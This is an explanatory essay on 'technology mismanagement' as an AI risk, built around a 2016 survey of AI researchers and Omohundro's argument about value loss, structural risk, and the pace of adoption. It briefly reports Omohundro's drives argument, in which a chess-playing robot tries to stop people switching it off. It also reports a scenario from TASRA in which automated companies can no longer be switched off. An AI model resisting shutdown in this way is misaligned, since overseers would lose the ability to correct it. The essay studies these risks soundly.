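# Technology mismanagement as an AI risk: how hurried development could cost people what they value

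## The 2016 survey and the argument it recorded

Technology mismanagement refers to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that come from how people develop and use it. Most public discussion of AI risk concerns machines that escape control, or criminals and armies that misuse them. Mismanagement is less dramatic and requires no hostile machine or person. People can build too quickly, apply what they do not yet understand, or let a useful machine displace something they cared about.

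The term "technology mismanagement" comes from a survey of 33 AI researchers that Daniel Faggella published in 2016 through his media company TechEmergence, later renamed Emerj. The best-known answer in that category came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who said that in the rush to build new technologies, people may lose touch with parts of their humanity that are precious to them.

What he feared can be called value loss, the disappearance or weakening of something that people valued and would still value on reflection, such as a skill, a friendship or a craft. The words "on reflection" exclude practices that people are content to give up after thinking it over. Hardly anyone who thinks about it wants to go back to scrubbing clothes by hand, so the end of that practice in a household is not a value loss. Other cases are less clear. In notes on a podcast he recorded in 2015,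 Omohundro mentions that children no longer learn to write by hand and that fewer people ride horses. Whether either is a value loss depends on what handwriting and riding gave people beyond a written page and a way to travel.

### The questions and the numbers

Faggella asked each researcher to name the most pressing AI risk of the next 20 years and of the next 100. All but one of the respondents held a PhD, according to *Risks of AI*, Emerj's account of the 20-year results. They answered in their own words, and Emerj then sorted the answers into categories.

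*TechEmergence Surveys Experts on AI Risks*, a short post by Faggella (2016), gives the 100-year shares as percentages to two decimal places. These convert easily to head counts, since each of the 33 people makes up about 3 percent of the total.

| Category | Next 20 years | Next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Automation and the economy | 36% (12 people) | 21% (7 people) |
| No risk | 18% (6 people) | – |
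| Mismanagement | 15% (5 people) | 27% (9 people) |
| Autonomous weapons | 12% (4 people) | – |

Faggella's post wrongly calls the 36 percent a majority. They were twelve of 33 people, the largest group but less than half. His post also describes the question as being about the "most likely" risk, while Emerj's account and its slide decks use "most pressing". The difference matters because a researcher may think mass unemployment is more likely than a war between autonomous weapons but still find the war more pressing.

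Several of the 20-year answers concern economic life. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach expected AI to bring out problems that society already has. Automation would raise productivity, he thought, but would not improve living conditions as long as people depend on wages. Andras Kornai and Daniel Berleant both named financial algorithms that make money for their owners and serve no wider human purpose. Stephen Thaler instead thought the greatest risk was the discovery that human minds are less wonderful than everyone had supposed, and the humiliation that would come with it.

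By Emerj's description, the "no risk" group includes both researchers who saw no real risk and researchers who did not name one, so its size does not show how many actually denied the risk. Emerj discusses Danko Nikolic alongside this group. He dismissed the dangers as science fiction, but in the same answer he expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor.

Over the longer horizon, mismanagement rises from five people to nine and takes first place, while automation falls from twelve to seven. Part of the rise may come from shorter answers rather than a considered view that jobs are the problem of the coming decades and human judgment is the problem of the century. In HuffPost's *Artificial Intelligence Risk*, Faggella described interviews with 12 experts, including Bach, Kornai, Berleant and others whose answers Emerj also printed. Some declined to look a century ahead, and most of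 those who did gave much the same answer as before, but in less detail. If the 33 did the same, their later answers may have fitted most easily under a broad heading such as mismanagement.

### Three worries under one label

"Mismanagement" is a broad heading, and the three men whose answers Emerj's slides place under it worried about different things. They are Omohundro, Pei Wang, a researcher at Temple University, and Mehdi Dastani, a computer scientist at Utrecht University.

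Wang feared that people would put immature research results into practice, but he did not oppose fast research. In 2012 he had debated the matter with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with roughly the range of human ability. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) reproduces the full exchange. Muehlhauser wanted the field to speed up work on safety and slow down work on capabilities. Wang disagreed. He wrote that nobody yet had the evidence or the argument to ask others to slow down, and that a ban on research because of imaginary risks would harm humanity as much as risky research does. He thought researchers would learn how to make such machines safe largely by building and teaching them. He granted that a machine with perfectly good goals can still do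 damage through ignorance in an unfamiliar situation. That concession is consistent with his later survey answer, which favored free research and slow deployment.

Dastani works on multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact on their owners' behalf. A bidding program on eBay is a simple example, and automated trading in financial markets is a larger one. According to HuffPost, he worried that growing interaction between autonomous systems could produce outcomes that people can neither predict nor trace, and might not want. In an Emerj interview, *When Many Intelligent Agents are Better than One*, he compared such systems to energy grids and food distribution. Society comes to depend on these networks, and by then no one directly controls all of their parts. He expected people to grow more dependent on intelligent systems in the same way, because they like the services.

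This account somewhat resembles Omohundro's, since in both people get into trouble willingly. But if engineers held back every research result until it was mature and could predict every interaction between their programs, Wang would have little left to fear and Dastani not much more. Omohundro's concern would remain and might even grow, because people rely more on a machine that never fails. The nine researchers under the mismanagement heading therefore cannot all be counted as supporting his argument.

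### What the survey can support

The sample is so small that one answer can affect the ranking. In the 100-year results, mismanagement leads automation by two people, so moving one answer from mismanagement to automation would produce a tie. The classification is also open to dispute. Dastani's answer, for example, describes machines that interact in ways nobody foresees, which could equally be classified as technical failure. Emerj concedes that it made the categories after the answers came in, that other categories were possible, and that 33 researchers do not represent an extensive consensus.

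Sorting answers to open questions after collecting them is normal, but outsiders can no longer check how Emerj did it. In November 2018 the company restricted the data behind its interactive graphic to its research members. Its slide decks remain as a first-hand record, but they show the answers in the same categories, including the ones that were oddly placed.

Faggella does not explain how he chose the 33 researchers. A companion poll, Emerj's *Could Artificial Intelligence Become Conscious?*, also reports the views of 33 researchers, whom the company reached over five months through interviews and surveys with its "guests" and with well-known figures in AGI research. Faggella dates that poll to 2015 in *Conscious AI*, so the answers about risk probably come from the same year. Omohundro had been a guest on the company's podcast, in Emerj's *How Can We Safely Build Something Smarter Than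 Us?*, where he talked about matching security measures to the intelligence of machines. If the risk survey drew on the same group, it overrepresented people who already enjoyed talking about the far future.

Later surveys were broader. The blog Slate Star Codex describes one that Grace and colleagues sent to 1,634 experts, 352 of whom responded. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on thousands of open-ended answers that a research team coded by hand. In a University of Queensland study (2026), experts ranked competitive pressure and governance failures among the top priorities, which is close to what "mismanagement" suggests.

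So the survey is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed in 2015 or 2016. It is interesting because it recorded an argument that most lists of AI risks left out, but support for that argument has to come from something other than the number of people who held it.

### Omohundro's fuller argument

Omohundro was an unexpected person to make this argument. He took a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, taught computer science at the University of Illinois and later ran Self-Aware Systems, a think tank on intelligent technology. He is best known for a technical argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself, gather resources and copy itself, tendencies he called the basic AI drives. In a 2016 post, he wrote that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to keep people from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. That danger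 comes from a machine behaving badly, while the one in his survey answer could arise without such a machine.

Five years before the survey appeared, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel interviewed Omohundro in *The Global Brain, Existential Risks, and the Future of AGI* (Goertzel, 2011). He asked about existential risks, the usual term for threats to the survival or the whole future of humankind. Omohundro disliked the phrase because it presupposes that people know exactly which "existence" is at risk. He thought the meaning was clear enough for an animal's death or a species' extinction. But once people can alter their own genomes and bodies, he said, death and extinction become vague, and it gets much harder to tell when something precious has been lost.

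He added a reason that does not depend on genetic engineering. He saw humanity as lying as much in relationships and culture as in individual bodies and minds. Unlike a body, a culture has no boundary or time of death, and it changes constantly, so it can lose something without anybody being able to say when. On this view, the biggest existential risk is that people will fail to identify the qualities that matter most to them, or will let technological forces eliminate those qualities when the same forces might have strengthened them.

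Omohundro then named some. Many are ties between people: friendship, family and children, love and sexuality, caring for others, cooperation. He also named art, music, poetry, stories, humor, joy, curiosity, creativity and the love of learning. He offered this loose list as a sample. Nearly everything on it is something people do or share, often with each other. Unlike a painting, which can survive unseen in a vault for a century, friendship and the love of learning would be lost if people stopped keeping them up.

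In his interview, Goertzel worried about measuring these precious qualities so that machines could protect them, because attempts to quantify them may, he said, destroy them. His example was standardized tests, which are meant to measure how well schools perform but which he thought have tended to inhibit children's creativity and love of learning. He gave no data for this, but the mechanism is easy to follow. A school judged by its test scores will teach to the test and spend less of the day on whatever the test leaves out. Goertzel saw something similar in the economy, where he believed market forces already produce "soulless" institutions that treat the human spirit as a commodity.

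Goertzel remarked in passing that humanity is a moving target, and wondered whether words like "family" and "poetry" mean anything apart from the whole of human culture. Omohundro agreed that many values make sense only within that whole. He said that to last, the entire culture has to pass through a new set of minds in every generation. In his account, each child absorbs what exists and then finds their own values, and whatever is hard to learn is quickly lost. He saw philosophy and moral codes as attempts to write down the results, but no substitute for living through the process.

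He then said that AGIs would probably gain speed rapidly, and that it might become hard to keep their evolution in step with human society. He hoped these machines could grow up inside human culture and absorb its values as children do. Given what he had just said about generations, the point extends naturally to technology in general, but he made it only about AGIs.

He still hoped that powerful technologies would enhance the qualities on his list, and he expected mathematical proof to yield protective systems that were safe in a strict sense. But he doubted that this kind of safety would be enough to preserve what he called the human spirit. The general public had hardly begun to consider the questions about identity that he thought most important, and he believed society had no system of discussion or decision-making that could handle them.

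### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the argument behind the survey answer runs like this:

1. Technology changes quickly, faster than people can work out what each change will cost them.
2. Competition prevents those who would like to slow down from doing so.
3. Practices that carried something valuable lapse, because a machine or a new habit takes their place.
4. People's wishes adjust to what is left, so that fewer and fewer of them miss what has gone.
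5. The result is a loss, by standards people would accept on reflection, and it is hard to undo.

Omohundro's single sentence of 2016 includes only the rush and the loss of something precious. It does not explain why people rush, why they might fail to notice, or why they could not simply go back. The five steps are a reconstruction, mostly from later work on competition, skills and how people's preferences form.

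His own writings fill some of the gaps, and they best support the claim about competition. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems are imminent*, argued that keeping a human in the decision loop limits a system to human speed, which gives competitors a reason to remove the human. Examples include high-frequency trading, where milliseconds decide who profits, and missile defense, where speed can decide who lives. The abstract of *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013) likewise attributes the rapid development of autonomous systems to military and economic pressure. Both texts are about such systems, and neither shows that the same pressure erodes friendship or the love of learning.

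He described culture as something that must pass through new minds in every generation, which suggests how practices could lapse. If one generation has no occasion to learn something, the next has fewer people to learn it from. He said less about the difficulty of going back. He told Goertzel that design mistakes might quickly become irreversible if one dominant AI governed everything, but that is a much narrower case than the gradual decline of a craft. Almost nothing he wrote supports the idea that people's wishes adjust, except perhaps the words "lose touch".

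The argument depends heavily on people's wishes adjusting to what they have lost. If people kept missing it, many would try to revive it, and a fair number of losses would be temporary. But the same adjustment also creates a problem for the conclusion. The more completely wishes adapt, the fewer people remain who would call the outcome a loss, and anyone who still does needs a standard other than what people want at the time.

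## How value loss differs from technical failure and misuse

The five steps don't require a machine to break down or a person to mean harm, so the argument is hard to place in the writing on AI risk, much of which sorts harms into accidents and misuse. An accident, or technical failure, is harm from a system that behaves in a way its makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a working system for a bad end, such as a fraudster who sends convincing fake audio. Pei Wang's survey answer, about immature research results, mostly concerns accidents, while Omohundro's fits neither group.

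### The structural view

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out a great deal. Both were political scientists at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, which Dafoe directed. Those two categories cover only the last step before a harm, either the system that failed or the person who abused it. Policymakers then focus on the same step, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the causes often lie further back, in how a technology has changed incentives and surroundings. Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises in this way, even when the technology works and nobody misuses it.

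One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is the European railway system before the First World War. Its timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent account of the war's origins, this pressure helped to start and widen a conflict that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty, even though the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the example is better as an illustration of a structural cause than as proof of one.

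Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether changing one agent's behavior would have averted the harm. For misuse, that agent is the malicious user, and for an accident, it is an engineer who could have been more patient, competent or cautious. Where the causes are structural, the level of risk would stay about the same even if one agent acted differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, gives a practical reason: many people could set off the avalanche, so a policy aimed at individuals would have to stop every one of them.

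The test is less simple than it sounds, because an apparent technical failure can also have causes in the market and in people's careers. In their other main example, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, with some reason. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or predict her path. But Uber's engineers had also deliberately switched off the emergency brake. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

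Zwetsloot and Dafoe's further claim that the car detected Herzberg early enough for the brake to prevent the crash is less certain. MIT Technology Review reported from the preliminary findings that the brake would have reacted about 1.3 seconds before impact, and that investigators had not addressed whether this was enough. In its final report in November 2019, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's ineffective oversight of operators, and insufficient oversight by the state of Arizona. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports that the agency's chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link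 in a long chain of actions and decisions".

An attentive operator might well have saved Herzberg, so the answer to the test is plausibly yes for that one crash. The test makes more sense when applied to the risk over many drives. Uber would still have had the same brake settings and the same weak supervision with a different operator that night. The NTSB drew a similar lesson in a letter to the federal road safety regulator, citing the need for risk management requirements for all testing of automated vehicles on public roads.

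### A tutoring system that works

If a town's schools give every pupil an AI tutor for mathematics and some of its answers are wrong, that is an accident. The developer could find most of the errors before release by testing the tutor on problems with known answers, but would miss some on unusual questions. The developer is mainly responsible, and a school that ignores complaints is partly responsible. The developer can fix the tutor by releasing a corrected version, and teachers then have to clear up some misunderstandings.

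Now suppose the tutor's answers are right, but some pupils use it to cheat on their homework. A developer can check beforehand whether the tutor will hand over a finished assignment, but it cannot easily tell whether the pupil asking is cheating, since an honest pupil reviewing their own work may type the same question. The pupil is responsible, along with a school that gives marks for unsupervised work. Supervised exams would solve much of the problem without changing the software.

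In the last version, the tutor is correct, the pupils like it, and they do not cheat. But it helps so quickly that they are rarely stuck for long, and over several years they stop learning to enjoy hard problems. This is value loss if, on reflection, they would have wanted that enjoyment.

An accuracy test would miss value loss, and a satisfaction survey would show good results. A better test could detect some of it. Chin and colleagues describe three randomized trials by Liu and colleagues, in which people worked on fraction problems or reading passages with an AI assistant that the researchers then removed without warning. On the fractions, they solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up on more problems. A developer could run a similar trial before release, but it would measure skill and persistence, and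 a pupil may persist without enjoying the work. A change in taste might also take years to appear, and a company would not normally delay a popular product that long.

Trials can also miss harms that appear only when a technology is widely used. *TASRA*, a 2023 paper on large-scale AI risks, includes a fictional story about a chatbot that gives advice on personal stress. In a six-month trial, users report large benefits and almost never regret using it, but the trial does not include whole groups of friends. After release, friends who are all advised to get some distance from their stress encourage one another, and many leave their jobs or colleges together. A trial of the tutor in one class could miss a similar group effect, because the pupils' friends in other classes would still be struggling with hard problems and talking about them.

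It is also hard to say who is responsible. *No One to Blame* (2026) sets out nine conditions under which people cannot hold anyone accountable for harm from AI. One is that responsibility is spread across roles, teams and organizations until nobody is answerable. With the tutor there is the further problem that everyone did their part well: the developer built an accurate product, the school bought something that worked, and the pupils were happy with it.

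A software update would not be enough, since there is no error to correct. Schools would have to set aside time without the tutor and find teachers who can make being stuck worthwhile. Schools already do something similar with calculators, which, as Chin and colleagues mention, they usually hold back until pupils have learned basic arithmetic. If only one school sets aside time without the tutor, its results may fall behind its neighbors', the kind of competitive pressure Dafoe calls value erosion.

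### Why value loss is narrower than structural risk

Structural risk describes how a harm comes about, whereas value loss describes what people lose. Much structural risk doesn't involve losing things like friendship or the love of learning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example is nuclear war. If AI helped one state find another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to strike back, and in a crisis even a government with defensive aims would feel pressure to attack first. The fighting itself might not involve AI. They also mention monopoly, which could follow if AI favors big companies. A nuclear war would be obvious to everyone and a monopoly's customers can at least see the prices, but pupils who never learned to enjoy a hard problem have no similar sign that they are missing anything.

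Value loss can also be accidental. In another story from *TASRA*, an email assistant learns from how often people send the messages it suggests. Users send more of these messages when the assistant makes them nervous about the recipient, so it gradually teaches a large part of the population to keep secrets and take offense. Its makers didn't intend this, and afterwards wish they had asked users how they felt about their email. The assistant damages trust between people, but the cause is partly a badly chosen training signal, which engineers could change. Omohundro's argument is most distinctive in cases where there is no such fault.

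In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) offers another way to sort AI disasters, by who wanted the outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators did not. In an accident, those in power did not want it, but it happened through error. She found the categories less helpful for specific scenarios, such as one in which AI gives a group of people what they want while sacrificing future or distant resources they do not care about. In the tutor example, the pupils who get the quick answers they want are also the people harmed, and hardly anyone wanted the combined result of ten thousand such answers.

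### Sorting harms by accountability

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) tried to cover every societal-scale harm from AI with one decision tree. They borrowed the method from safety engineers, who list possible failures by asking questions whose answers cover every case. Critch and Russell ask whether a unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If so, they ask whether that group expected a major impact on society, whether it expected a substantial risk, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state.

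| Type | When a harm belongs here | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is primarily accountable | The 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies briefly cut US share values by over $1 trillion |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major impact | The advice chatbot |
| 3. Worse than expected | They expected a major impact but no substantial risk | The email assistant |
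| 4. Willful indifference | They expected harm but did not aim at it | A company keeps a profitable system that creates problems for its users |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Creators outside government intend harm | Delivery drones that criminals convert to carry explosives |
| 6. State weaponization | State actors intend harm | Armed drones in war |

Critch and Russell concede that it proves little that their taxonomy covers every harm, since sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover them all. They chose to sort by accountability because it bears on where to look for risks and which policies might work.

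Value loss can fall under several types in the tree. It belongs under Type 1 when it comes from many products by many companies, as Omohundro seems to picture it. If one company made the tutor and expected only better marks, the loss is Type 3. If the company later learns of the loss and carries on because sales are good, the loss becomes Type 4, even though neither it nor the software has changed. A company can therefore become responsible for a loss that was at first nobody's fault. The scheme is less helpful about the schools and parents who adopted the tutor, because Types 2 to 6 depend entirely on what its creators expected and intended.

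The most detailed Type 1 story begins much like a gradual value loss. Companies use AI to automate management, then most other jobs, and firms that keep human workers fall behind. For years the average quality of life improves almost everywhere. Eventually the automated companies trade mainly with one another and stop serving people, and by then nobody can switch them off. But the story ends with shortages of drinking water and oxygen, whereas a society could lose the things Omohundro feared for without running short of either.

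Critch and Russell come closer to his concern in a technical discussion of "assistance games", models in which a machine tries to serve a person's preferences but has to learn what they are from the person's behavior. Its uncertainty about those preferences gives the machine less reason to deceive or manipulate its user. But the simplest form of the model does not account for technology that changes the preferences themselves. If using a tutor built this way led pupils to want quick answers, the tutor would correctly learn that preference and give them quick answers.

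### Whether gradual loss is a loss of control

People often describe the worst AI accidents as a "loss of control", usually meaning that humans can no longer restrain a machine. Chin and colleagues instead define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it comes whatever anyone does.

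On their account, being in control takes four things:

- A person or group must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting.
- They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls "requisite variety".
- The smaller goals must serve the larger ones, with ideals at the top.

People can therefore lose control without any machine gaining it, and can lose it over one thing while keeping it over another.

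Gradual loss fits this definition fairly well as long as people's highest ideals don't change. Chin and colleagues give the example of someone radicalized by online content, who may still want a fair and peaceful society but now pursues goals that work against it, and experiences the change as a genuine preference. Humanity as a whole, they argue, could lose control in a similar way, through many small decisions to delegate that are often reasonable individually. A pupil who still cares about understanding mathematics but spends every evening collecting answers has lost some control in this sense.

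This definition of control no longer captures value loss once people's ideals change too. Chin and colleagues write that control is separate from the "goodness" of goals. A pupil who never came to care about hard problems, and who wants correct homework and gets it, is fully in control. If people's wishes adjust as completely as the fourth step of the argument supposes, the loss is complete, but the definition does not count it.

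Their treatment of skills has a similar limit. They point out that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, and that this hardly matters because matches do it better. They think losing a skill is acceptable if people end up with more overall capacity. That makes sense for skills that are only a means to something else, as fire-lighting mostly was. But for a pupil who enjoys struggling with a problem, a faster way to the answer doesn't replace the struggle.

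### Do the categories hide negligence?

The AI researcher David Krueger objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), he argued that the word "accident" lets developers off too lightly because it suggests nobody could have foreseen the harm, when the danger was often obvious and people failed to take it seriously. He also objected to "misuse" because it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thought most of the danger comes from people who are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He later clarified that he objected mainly to treating the two words as the only options.

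Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied that the word "accident", when applied to a product, seems to him to assign blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded as if no particular person or organization had done wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but still thought "structural" often described reality better. He worried that otherwise people would simply ask developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

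Both points apply to value loss. A company could easily describe its pupils' fading interest in mathematics as a structural problem and change nothing. Telling its engineers to take more care would not help much either, because they had already built an accurate tutor.

These categories also overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, and describes the Uber crash as partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk.

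In the discussion under Krueger's post, Steven Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse are poor categories for AGI risks, but he wanted to keep a narrower distinction between systems that do what their designers intended and systems that do things their designers never wanted. Krueger doubted that even this distinction was clear, because intentions are incomplete specifications. Byrnes regarded the unclear cases as exceptions, but for value loss they are closer to the norm. The tutor's designers, for example, intended it to give clear explanations, which it did, but they had no intention about what pupils would enjoy at eighteen.

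Byrnes's distinction is still useful for choosing a repair. If the tutor gives wrong answers, its makers can look for a fault in the software, but if it works as designed, someone has to change the design or how schools use it. Blame is a separate matter. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* set out the law's finer scale for it, which runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known risk of a side effect) and negligence (a risk that should have been known) down to accident, which nobody could have been expected to foresee. For the tutor's first developers, the harm might have been an accident. After the trials with the fraction problems, a company that never checks how its pupils cope without the tutor is closer to negligence.

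## Pace: when technology changes faster than people can judge it

Speed matters to Omohundro's argument because people need time to find out what a technology does to them and the ability to change course once they know. An AI tutor's effect on pupils' tastes, for example, may take most of a childhood to appear, and its developer will have released many new versions by then.

### Cultural lag and the Collingridge dilemma

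The American sociologist William Ogburn described the first difficulty in *Social Change* (1922). He called it cultural lag, the delay before customs, laws and institutions adjust to a new technology. One of his examples was industrial accidents. From about 1870, machines injured growing numbers of American workers, but the law still dated from a time of hand tools and small workshops. An injured worker had to sue and show that the employer had been negligent, and often lost if a workmate had caused the accident. Most states passed compensation laws only after 1910, so for some forty years families bore costs that a more up-to-date law would have spread.

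Ogburn's idea of cultural lag works better for accidents than for value loss, because almost everyone can agree on what a good adjustment to accidents would be. If the residents of a town stop knowing their neighbors and then stop expecting to, they have adjusted, and the lag is over by Ogburn's measure, even if they have lost something they valued.

David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know enough about its effects to decide what to change. Later they can see the effects, but factories, jobs and habits have come to depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unpaved roads. By the time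 people were more worried about exhaust fumes and traffic, they had built suburbs where it was hard to live without driving.

The dilemma describes a tendency, and leaded gasoline is one exception. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s, and governments managed to remove it after it was entrenched, though the last country to sell it for cars didn't stop until 2021. But governments had a blood test for the harm, and people agreed that lead in a child's blood was bad. A parent who suspects that an AI tutor has dulled a child's curiosity has no such test, and other parents may not agree that anything is wrong.

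### A simple model of the backlog

A small model can show how these difficulties combine. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that *r* important new technologies arrive each year, and that people need *T* years to assess each one, which means seeing its effects and deciding whether to accept them. The number that people have not yet assessed at any moment, *N*, is then:

*N* = *r* × *T*

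If four technologies arrive each year and each takes five years to assess, *N* is 20. If eight arrive each year instead, *N* doubles to 40, even though nobody has become slower or less careful.

This assumes that people can start on each technology as soon as it arrives. If they can only work on 15 at a time, and each takes five years, they finish three a year. Four arrive each year, so a queue forms and grows by one a year for as long as these rates hold. After 12 years there are 12 technologies in the queue. The newest will wait four years before anyone starts on it, and nine years before people have judged it.

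Collingridge's dilemma adds a third quantity, the time a technology takes to become hard to remove. If an assessment takes five years and the technology becomes hard to remove after ten, people have five years to act. If it becomes hard to remove after three, the assessment finishes two years too late, even with no backlog of technologies waiting to be assessed. Faster adoption can therefore do damage even if the number of inventions doesn't increase.

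The model treats all technologies alike, but most new products need little thought, and people can assess the important ones first. It also ignores the fact that some products will disappear before anyone has finished assessing them. However, it leaves out interactions between technologies too, and these make assessment harder, since 20 technologies form 190 pairs. For example, how a tutor affects a pupil's patience may depend on how the pupil's phone is affecting it at the same time.

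The most important omission here is AI's potential to help people assess new technologies. If AI doubled the rate at which technologies arrived but halved the time needed to assess each one, the backlog would stay the same size. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes something like this. In his scenario, people are harmed because they fail to adapt, but change stays slow enough for them to engage with it, at least if they use AI tools and build more agile institutions.

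Assessing a technology involves waiting for its effects and thinking about them, and AI can mainly speed up the thinking. It might survey ten thousand pupils and analyze their answers in an afternoon, but learning how a technology affects eight-year-olds by the time they are eighteen would still take ten years. If four of the five years an assessment takes are spent waiting, even instant analysis would cut the backlog only from 20 to 16.

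### A century of change in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at the nonprofit Forethought, think arrivals could rise much more than twofold. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argued that AI able to do research could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade or less. The number of human researchers grows by a few percent a year, while AI research labor could grow far faster because developers can run more copies on more chips and make each copy more efficient. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says that through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, society could progress only as fast as people could produce new ideas and put them to use.

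MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The 13-day Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours. Decision-makers would think no faster than before, and their institutions would largely work at their old speed. An American president's four-year term would span forty years of new technology, and a child who started school at the beginning of the century would be about sixteen at the end of it. In the backlog model, if technologies arrive ten times as fast, the number left unassessed rises from 20 to 200.

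They accept that people could leave some of the resulting problems to later, more capable AI systems. But some decisions would come early and be hard to reverse, and waiting would amount to making them by default. Their examples include decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-assisted seizures of power, and the treatment of digital minds.

Most of those are decisions a government would know it was facing. But hardly anyone decides that people should stop enjoying hard problems or lose touch with their neighbors. Such losses come from what people use every day, so a burst of invention would cause them quickly only if the inventions also reached daily life quickly.

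### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that they would. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but did so over decades. The full essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published, separates four things that happen at different speeds:

- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
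- Innovation turns the methods into products.
- Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads, and it may require changes to firms, norms and laws.

Electricity shows why diffusion can take so long. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, once they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

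Narayanan and Kapoor find similar delays in AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Prospect describes two of their examples. Hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real use. Self-driving cars have taken far longer than their makers expected because so many unusual situations come up on the road.

If they are right, the backlog model should use a lower rate of arrivals. No one needs to assess how a new laboratory method affects family life until families start to use it, and people would have decades to see what was happening.

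There are two main replies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The second reply is that capable AI could help with its own adoption, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, sets out the argument that such systems might adapt to each organization, solve the problems that hold up their own use, and learn on the job.

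The slow-diffusion argument also applies less well to value loss. Hospitals and carmakers adopt new technology slowly because regulators inspect them and injured people sue them. No comparable check applies to an app that writes birthday messages or keeps someone company in the evening. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to the same review. The checks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are therefore weakest around friendship, conversation and learning, which Omohundro was most worried about.

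### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended.

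When METR introduced the measure, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) reported a time horizon of around 50 minutes for the best models, doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's plot showed the horizon doubling every four months before the update. It also reports that the update added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially. The horizon grows a little over threefold a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

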